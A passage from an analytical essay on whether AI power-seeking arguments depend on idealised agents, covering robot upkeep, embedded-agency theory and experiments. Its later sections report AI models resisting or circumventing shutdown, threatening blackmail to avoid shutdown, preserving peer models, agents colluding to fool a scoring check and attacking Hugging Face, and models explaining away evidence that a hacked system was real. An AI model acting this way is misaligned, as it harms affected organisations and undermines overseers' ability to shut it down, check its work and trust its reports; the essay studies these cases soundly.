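Lee's point about breakdowns matters because the number of robots that a steady rate of production can sustain is that rate multiplied by how long each robot lasts. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. At 3 million a year, the robot workforce would level off at 30 million if each robot lasted ten years, at 3 million if each lasted one year, and at about 58,000 if each lasted a week and nobody repaired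 them. For comparison, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the AI population.

Production of humanoid robots is small but growing fast. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 were made in 2025, most of them not yet capable of much useful work. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports an estimate that nearly 25,000 were shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. About 70% of these went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. The rest mostly do one job in one controlled area. According to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), humanoids at Xiaomi's car plant succeed 98% of the time at fitting nuts, one percentage point behind people, and 90% of the time at sorting parts.

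Factories also have more than five million industrial robots of other kinds, a record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Lee expects specialised machines like these to keep doing most of the work while people bring them parts and repair them. If so, automation could cover 99% of a job and AI could still depend completely on the person who does the last 1%.

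In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path into stages. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce any output, however poor. So far, removing people from any major industry would have stopped all output, because machines such as tractors need people to operate them. An industry reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would do more damage than losing the people, and "supremacy" when people only hinder the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Cotra's median date for parity in the whole business of producing AI as mid-2032. The post's own median is late 2034, for a harder milestone that also includes the ability to win wars. Parity comes after adequacy, so both dates imply that AI could sustain itself, if only barely, somewhat sooner. These are individual judgements about something that has never happened,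 and the gap between them and Lee's 50 years is too wide to justify planning around any single date.

An AI might need much less than today's industry if it were willing to start small. Suppose everyone died and left behind one very capable AI on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It could scavenge more chips and panels, run a copy of itself on each new chip, and work towards a simpler way of making chips during the decades that the old ones lasted. Sceptics reply that the power grid would fail within days and that the robots would soon break. The outcome depends on whether each robot can build or restore more than one other robot before it wears out. If it can, the robot population grows. If it averages only 0.9, the population eventually dies out. Today's humanoids are far from being able to replace themselves this way, but doing so would be much easier than replacing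 tens of millions of people.

### The argument that upkeep makes AI lethal

The systems theorist Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen draw the opposite conclusion to Neyer's. They argue that meeting the needs of self-sufficient machines would eventually kill everyone, whatever goals the machines started with. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a machine is made of.

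*The convergent dynamic we missed* treats an advanced AI as a population of parts that changes as the AI makes new hardware and learns new code. Some parts happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or get copied, and these parts become more common. This can happen without any part having a goal, just as bacteria can evolve resistance to antibiotics without wanting to. Making and running chips requires conditions very different from those people need, such as furnaces hot enough to melt silicon. According to the paper, selection therefore favours, over time, parts that make the world more suitable for machines and less suitable for life. Landry adds that no control system could simulate, detect and correct all of these effects.

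*Substrate Needs Convergence* states the conclusion most strongly. It argues that a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle, and that the only way to be safe from AGI is therefore not to build it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises the argument without taking a side, although its writer reports becoming less sceptical while studying it.

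The argument depends on parts wearing out and needing replacement. It needs none of the idealisations, such as that the AI plans well, knows its world or even has stable goals. So anyone who rejects the power-seeking theorems because real machines decay still has to answer this argument.

Selection can be powerful. A variant that starts as one part in a million and spreads 1% faster than its rivals in each generation makes up half the population after about 1,400 generations. But selection needs variation to work on, and machines can suppress accidental variation far better than organisms can. Error-correcting codes, a more efficient relative of the three-way vote, can make the chance of an uncorrected copying error as small as anyone likes.

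This objection is strong for accidental changes to stored data but weaker for deliberate ones. An AI that has to find new materials and cope with new kinds of damage will keep redesigning itself, and an error-correcting code preserves a harmful redesign just as reliably as a good one. Hardware also varies in ways that no code can correct.

Ellen and Landry still have to show that nothing could keep the harmful changes in check. Landry appeals partly to Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way. Ellen admits in a comment on *The Control Problem*, Ellen's own essay, that Landry's answers on this need more explanation. The theorem covers all possible programs, but an engineer can choose to use only those that are easy to check. Like the complexity results, it does not rule out a method that works well enough, only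 one that always works.

Another objection is that one AI in control of all its parts could hold back any that spread too far. Ellen replies that restraint would have to be almost universal, because a single group of parts that kept expanding could do all the damage. That is true if nothing stops the group. Cells in the human body also mutate and compete, yet the body usually prevents cancer for decades. It often fails in the end, and Landry and Ellen predict roughly the same for machines. But their argument includes no rate, so it can't show whether the failure would come after fifty years or after ten million, which would matter much less to people.

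## Theories of agents that are part of their world

The standard models can't represent wear and repair, which happen to the agent itself. In those models, nothing in the world can damage or copy the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The agent also can't be wrong about its own rule, because the models give it no beliefs about that rule.

### What breaks when the world can change the agent

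The standard value formula for an MDP assumes that the agent will still be following the best policy when it reaches the next state. Suppose a robot can overheat its processor to gain 5 extra points now, with a 20% chance of scrambling its decision rule. The next state is worth 100 to an intact robot and 40 to a scrambled one. The formula values overheating at 105 and holding back at 100, so the robot overheats. Its average score is 5 + 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 93, which is less than the 100 it would get by holding back.

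A designer could fix this case by adding a "scrambled" state. To cover every kind of damage, the designer would have to include the agent's whole decision rule in the state. The agent would then have to predict a world that includes its own prediction process, using a model small enough for the agent to store.

Memory can also cause trouble. Orseau and Ring point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can alter it. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard two matching sounds is 97% sure where the tiger is. If there is a 10% chance that something has swapped left and right in its records, it should be only about 88% sure. The expected result of opening the other door then changes from a gain of 6.7 to a loss of 3.7.

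AIXI has an extreme version of this blind spot. LessWrong's *Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", because it can't represent outside events changing its computation. Hutter has disputed this, arguing that people long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. If Yudkowsky is right, this idealisation makes an agent reckless. An agent that understood its own fragility would have more reason for the caution Neyer expects, but also more reason to protect its hardware from people.

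### Four problems for an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant contrast their video-game player with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and is made of the same kind of parts. They divide her difficulties into four overlapping problems.

The problem of decision theory is how Emmy should compare her options. If she knows her own program, she may be able to prove what she will do, and then she has to work out what would happen if she did something else. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It takes the $10 unless it can prove a statement P: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

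If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true. According to Löb's theorem, if a logical system can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, the system can prove the statement. So P has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

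People have no trouble taking the $10, but nobody can fully explain how they reason about the option they reject. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own actions doesn't reliably help. For example, an agent that expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits might never turn right, because it associates turning right with being damaged.

Emmy's second problem is that her model of the world has to be much smaller than the world, so the true description isn't among the possibilities she considers. Bayesian learning can then go wrong even in simple cases. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 25% of the time and that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. Whenever heads are five ahead, the agent is more than 99% sure of 75%. Later, tails will be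 five ahead and it will be just as sure of 25%, and it will keep switching between the two without ever settling on one.

Robust delegation is the problem of building or becoming a more capable successor that keeps the original goal. Bostrom listed keeping one's goals unchanged as a convergent instrumental value. An agent outside the world does this automatically, but Emmy has to trust future versions of herself whose actions she can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant explain that agents who trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning become inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. Agents who trust their future selves without a reason tend to put tasks off for ever, since a later self can always do them. The solutions so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers. A real AI might therefore want to preserve its goals without knowing how, which could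 make it reluctant to improve itself.

The last problem, subsystem alignment, is how to stop an agent's parts from working against it. An agent trying to save the world might start a sub-agent that only tries to make money, and the sub-agent might propose plans that look profitable but wreck the world. An agent that searches widely for solutions could also create a sub-agent with different goals by accident. If the sub-agent realised it was being tested, it might perform well just to be kept.

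### An agent that its environment computes

The most thorough attempt to put the agent inside the world is Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They call the usual agent immortal and bring it into the world in two steps. In the first step, the agent's program and memory become part of the environment. At each moment the agent proposes a program for its next self, and the environment determines what that program will be. An infinitely fast machine outside the world still runs the agent's program. In the second step, the environment runs it instead, so the agent gets only as much computation as its physical circumstances allow.

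The best agent is then the starting program π₁, of at most l bits, with the highest value V, where

V(history) = Σ ρ(π | history) · [ γ · u(history, π) + V(history, π) ], summing over π

π is what the agent's part of the world becomes next, ρ is the probability of that, u is the utility and γ is the weight given to that moment. The formula has no "max" because, after the start, the laws of the world determine everything, including what the agent does.

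Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best starting pattern may have to detect and avoid them. The starting pattern needn't contain any representation of its goal.

Like bounded optimality, the framework still relies on an ideal designer who picks the best starting program from outside. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful, since it implies very little about agents in general. Orseau and Ring observe that once the environment contains an agent's program, no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in all worlds, because for any agent there is a world that gives it no reward and rewards all the others.

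### Agents that reason about equals

If two agents each try to simulate the other, neither finishes, because every simulation contains another one. Reflective oracles avoid this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves use it. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one-half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any predictable answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one-half, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

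With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can treat equally powerful agents as ordinary parts of its world. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a computer can produce answers that eventually converge on the oracle's. But they consider the approach's reliance on unlimited computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own intelligence.

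Logical induction drops the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. In ordinary probability theory, an agent that knows the rules of arithmetic must already be certain of the trillionth digit of π. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed treating probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices meet their criterion if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

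Their algorithm would run on a real computer, but far too slowly to be useful. Some slowness is unavoidable. If the prices took only polynomial time to calculate, a trader could calculate today's price for the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and the trader buys. Otherwise it is false and the trader sells. The trader gains at least 50 cents each time and can repeat this every day with a new statement.

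### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, deals with worlds too complicated for the agent to describe in full. A hypothesis can cover only part of the world. Formally, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result across that set. If a hypothesis specifies only that every second digit in a sequence is 0, the agent bets on those digits and declines even-odds bets on the rest.

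This pessimism could make an AI either gentler or more aggressive. The earlier agent has a future worth 100 and could gain 10 by stripping a region. If it knows only that the chance of destroying something vital is between 0 and 20%, it assumes 20%. Stripping the region is then worth 88 and leaving it alone is worth 100, so the agent leaves it alone. But if people might also switch the agent off unless it strips the region, and it knows only that the chance of this is between 0 and 30%, it assumes 30%. Leaving the region alone is then worth 70, so the agent strips it.

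The basic theory still separates the agent from its environment. Kosoy and Appel try to remove this separation in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), where each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the programs running in it, which may include the agent's own.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

In 2025, two groups returned to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct repair, having AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. They prove that this can fail even in a very simple world, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident about what it will observe. The proof relies on worst-case actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose them. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any such world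 that involves no chance.

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* consider whole universes that contain them, so they can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that expects its opponent to match its choice with probability p expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates if p exceeds about 71%. A standard agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, so it always defects.

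The paper suggests that this kind of reasoning could help many AI agents built on the same model coordinate with little communication. That would make copies more trustworthy to one another than Neyer expects, though not necessarily to people. The theory doesn't settle how an agent could safely modify its own decision procedure.

### No theorem about power-seeking yet

| Theory | What it removes | What it keeps |
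|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedded intelligence | The agent's outside position, immortality and free computation | An ideal designer outside the world |
| Reflective oracles | The ban on equally powerful agents in the agent's world | Unlimited computation |
| Logical induction | Knowledge of everything that follows from one's beliefs | Far more computation than is practical, and no account of action |
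| Infra-Bayesianism | The need for a complete and correct hypothesis | Free computation and, in the basic version, an outside position |
| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | The separation between beliefs about oneself and about the world | Unlimited computation, and one oracle that all agents share |

None of these theories seems to have produced a theorem about power-seeking. Their main results concern prediction, learning and cooperation. None of them explicitly models upkeep either, although Orseau and Ring's ρ could describe a machine that wears out.

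The closest argument is in an earlier paper by Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They consider a reward-seeking agent that can alter its own inputs and whose program the environment can overwrite. Such an agent can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so it can increase its total reward only by lasting for more steps. Ring and Orseau conclude that it would behave like an agent whose only task is to survive. This supports Omohundro's drive for self-preservation, but only for agents that care about the reward signal itself, and their computation is still assumed to use no resources.

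*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that for any deterministic policy, there are beliefs under which an embedded agent considers that policy best. One such policy is to shut down whenever someone asks. The agent might believe that any departure from this policy would be evidence of living in a terrible universe, so it would never collect the data to find out otherwise. This makes a general theorem about power-seeking hard to prove, because it would have to restrict the agent's beliefs or count them the way Turner and colleagues count goals.

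Their counting argument might carry over to Orseau and Ring's framework, because choosing a starting program amounts to choosing a gamble over histories. This would require showing that programs which stay intact lead to more outcomes than programs which fall apart. That isn't obvious, since the scrap from a wrecked machine can be arranged in many ways. As with Turner's twitching dead agent, the answer would depend on which differences count as separate outcomes.

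### Whether "agent" is the wrong model

Flint (2021), in *Pitfalls of the agent model*, argues that the problem starts with dividing the world into an agent and an environment. Models that do this usually also assume that the agent's policy never changes. A theorist could let actions change the policy, but then the basic theorems of reinforcement learning would no longer apply.

Flint lists twelve ways the assumption misleads people or machines. Engineers who think an AI must run a fixed decision procedure will build one that does, and then have to solve a wide range of hard problems before they switch it on. An AI that sees itself this way might not understand people's attempts to modify it. If it sees people this way, it might mistake a child's present wishes for permanent values. Flint wants a "post-agent model" but doesn't supply one.

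Some of these pitfalls seem to confuse a fixed policy with fixed behaviour. Flint warns, for instance, that an AI might fight a rival it could have negotiated with, but a fixed policy can still include accepting a good offer. The point about engineers is stronger, because they can choose to build systems that people keep correcting. They would still need to address Omohundro's expectation that systems with goals would protect those goals from change. If he is right, a capable AI might make Flint's assumption come true.

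Most of these theories belong to a field called agent foundations. One defender of the field compares it to non-Euclidean geometry, the study of spaces where the usual rules about parallel lines fail. The defender describes the field as studying a strange world in which agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. The defender concedes that this world isn't a simplified version of ours, but says that many features of our own decisions have counterparts there. The same defender wasn't sure that anyone should tie this work to AI risk.

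Others in the field aim for theories that don't need perfect predictors. They compare beginning with idealised models to Newtonian mechanics, which starts with frictionless surfaces and adds friction later. Demski and Garrabrant likewise argue that a model can explain something without being practical to run, but they admit that what makes a model impractical sometimes also makes it too unlike what it is supposed to explain.

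I think the geometry comparison suits AI better than it suits people, because a company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, while no person meets an exact copy of themselves. Geometers can test which geometry applies to a real surface by measuring it. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has angles that add up to 270°, not 180° as they would on a flat surface. Agent foundations needs similar measurements. One might be how often copies of an AI system cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and whether they cooperate less when they believe the other player is a different system.

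## What current AI systems, which have all these limits, do

Today's AI systems have every limit that the idealised models leave out. A language model such as Claude or GPT, given tools to act as an agent, sees only part of its situation, has a fixed amount of computation for each task and runs on hardware that people maintain. If instrumental convergence depends on the idealisations, such agents should rarely resist shutdown or collect resources. If it doesn't, they should sometimes do these things, though probably with many blunders.

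### Consistent errors and random ones

An idealised agent with the wrong goal goes wrong in the same direction every time, whereas a limited agent may simply be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is of each kind. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

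Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose two coding agents each face ten tests, and a failure counts as an error of 1. One always fails the same three, while the other fails each test 30% of the time. Both pass 70% on average, but the first agent's incoherence is 0 and the second's is 0.7.

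Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This might be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Both were about equally accurate, but variance made up a considerably larger share of the error in the long attempts.

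Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, both consistent and erratic. Their remaining errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions but at least as erratic on the hardest ones, though this last trend is noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks solely to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Even with this training, larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

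The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure doesn't fully support this, because a model can become more incoherent by improving. If the first coding agent learns to pass each of its three hard tests a third of the time, its incoherence rises from 0 to 0.33. Their tasks had known right answers, and the researchers didn't think that training had rewarded the wrong thing. If training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve. The models they tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

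Random errors are easier to remove than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging is less useful to an agent whose first attempt can't be undone. But a group of agents may need only one of them to succeed. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of getting into a system, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.9%.

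Hägele and colleagues point out that random errors usually build up over a long task unless they are corrected. For example, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

### Simulated worlds where agents pay to stay alive

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the resource model with upkeep added. Masumori and Ikegami placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put, gains 50 from each energy source it reaches, and dies when it runs out. It can also give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions include these rules but no goal.

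The agents gathered energy anyway. Where energy was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4o-mini reproduced until their population was growing exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami then placed pairs of agents side by side, each with 20 units of energy, on a grid that had no more. In some trials they added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when told it was a game |
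|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

One of the five peaceful models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy to its neighbour in 83% of the ordinary trials.

All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would appear about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence made no difference.

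An attack couldn't keep the attacker alive for long, because 20 units of energy last at most 20 steps and taking a neighbour's energy could at most double that. But each agent saw only the squares around it, so it couldn't rule out finding energy further away. Unlike the AI in Neyer's argument, it also had no reason to think it needed its neighbour alive.

In another test, the agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure. On a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed a zone that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

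Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models learned something like a survival instinct from human writing. A less dramatic explanation is that the instructions prompted a survival story, since they include a warning of death, killing as an option and a request for each agent's "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's restraint in the game version as a sign that its aggression elsewhere was genuine, but the restraint could equally mean that the model adopts whatever role the wording suggests.

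Avoiding the poison may also have helped with the task, since a dead agent can't bring back treasure. Even the models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route. There is also no clear trend with capability. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and walked into the poison when told to.

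### Refusing to shut down

Shutdown experiments can test self-preservation without a fictional scenario. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses the most comprehensive one, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that this instruction took priority over "literally any other", Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

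A team at Google DeepMind looked for the cause in a similar set-up, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. The results are in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
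| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The team counted any delay as a failure, including an attempt to save work or submit answers early, which makes the 7% less alarming. In 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning, the model raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

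The team concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive does. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that set-up is probably below 0.3%. But the team didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most.

One commenter objected that the finding is no evidence against instrumental convergence. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is acting like Omohundro's chess robot, and neither has to value survival for its own sake. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning here, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful thing that might help with a task. Another commenter distinguished this "narrow" convergence, which depends on the task, from a general habit of self-preservation that a model might acquire in training. The commenter thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results.

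Narrow resistance already counts as instrumental convergence under Bostrom's definition, which concerns what is useful for many goals and doesn't require a separate drive. The distinction still matters to anyone who has to switch a system off. Narrow resistance ends with the task, as the table's last row illustrates, but a general habit of resisting would continue.

Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which no model could do serious harm, and that most of their 13 models showed little sign of resistance. He also describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. The emails supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail, so the experiment is better evidence that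 a model can use such leverage than that it would look for it.

Models sometimes protect each other, too. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models running, which the researchers call peer preservation. They did so more when they knew that other models existed. Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously explain this, because it is hard to see how another model's survival would help with the assigned task. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either explanation is right, resistance to shutdown can have causes that the power-seeking theorems don't include.

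### OpenAI's agents and a check that didn't exist

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

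Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. The test's designers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scoring system would also check how they got the answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked. Other agents joined to get solutions to particular tasks, or access that the whole group could use.

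OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to METR, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The incident therefore involved both instrumental convergence and ignorance, and the ignorance made the agents more dangerous. They collected information, access and allies, which are useful for almost any task of this sort, but they thought they needed so much only because they were wrong about the scoring. An agent with the same aim and perfect information would still have cheated, but it would have had no reason to attack another company.

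The agents were much less attached to keeping themselves running. Some ended or crashed their own runs so that others could learn something, and agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. The earlier calculation about stripping an unfamiliar region partly explains the choice of volunteers, since an agent with less to lose should accept a bigger risk. If its future is worth only 10 instead of 100, the highest risk it should accept rises from 9% to 50%. But the calculation can't explain why these agents took risks when the gain went to others. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain settings.

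At least one agent reasoned much as theories of bounded rationality recommend. It had prepared to tamper with the scoring, but gave up the plan after estimating that tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have a 20% chance of ruining its own result.

Neyer's prediction that ignorant, dependent machines would be gentle did poorly. The agents relied on OpenAI's computers, but some disabled their own machines while experimenting. A few days before the main events, heavy traffic from agents also knocked out a service they depended on. However, Neyer was describing an AI that wants to last for a long time, and these agents had at most a few days to finish one task.

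The agents' behaviour was also more uniform than the hot-mess theory would suggest. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. That looks like bias, in Hägele and colleagues' terms. But because the agents were persuading one another, this is weaker evidence than 533 separate experiments would be.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased research model, so other models might not have done the same. The investigators couldn't run that model. They also had to rely on other AI models to read most of the transcripts, and those models sometimes gave misleading accounts.

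### Evidence that Claude explained away

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

Ignorance alone does not seem to explain this. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its view after studying Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model what it had seen during the incident, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the system was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might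 do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and none of the idealised agents can do it. An agent in a POMDP updates its beliefs with a formula that contains no rewards, so its wishes can't affect what it believes. Suppose such an agent starts out 50% sure that a system is real rather than simulated, then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. It should end up 99.6% sure that the system is real. An agent that explains away every sign stays at 50%, and better sensors wouldn't help, because it would explain away their readings too.

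The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. An internal research model spent a long time testing its surroundings and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, but in most reruns it carried on, so it may have stopped by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 understood that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its mistake was closer to a simple lack of information.

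The models sought resources only for the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to get money to pay for a service it needed, then found a free alternative when that failed. Unlike the agent in the Bit Universe, which burns everything it can use, Mythos 5 looked only for what a single task required, but it still did real damage. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task, coordination between agents or attempts to hide what the models had done. In some cases the models tried to stop the exercise.

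The main alternative explanation is that the instructions told the models to hack something and assured them that it wasn't real. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but it is judging its own products. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models are safer on average but less predictable, with incoherence rising from 0.2 to 0.7 if each harmful run counts as an error of 1. Before every harmful action, the newer models also stated that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so nobody can be sure how they would behave in a real system.

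### How quickly the limits are moving

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases these times on professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' relevant experience on average. When an AI agent succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than these professionals.

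Models have improved so fast that METR has had trouble finding hard enough tasks. In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about one hour. By January 2026, METR (2026) reported that its updated collection still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

A 50% success rate is not much use to an agent that must avoid failure. Suppose a model has a ten-hour horizon, meaning that it succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks, and its risk of failure is the same every hour. It would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. On the same assumption, though, just over six doublings of the horizon would raise the 99% figure to ten hours. If horizons keep doubling quickly, unreliability may stop limiting AI agents much sooner than the gap between nine minutes and ten hours suggests.

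AI systems are also uneven at research. The investigators of the OpenAI incident could not have studied so much material in six days without AI models to read it. But METR reports that one of these models missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

An AI may work far faster than people and still need them to check the results. METR chose its time-horizon tasks to capture skills needed for research or software engineering, not physical repairs, so a longer time horizon doesn't give an AI a way to replace a broken fan.

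## Which premises of the AI risk argument need the idealisation

An AI that can't replace a broken fan might still be dangerous. It depends on which steps of the argument for catastrophe assume an agent without such limits. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a leading version of that argument, and Thorstad labels its six premises. According to Carlsmith, by 2070:

1. Possibility: people will be able to build, at an affordable price, AI systems that are powerful and pursue goals.
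2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Power-seeking: some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

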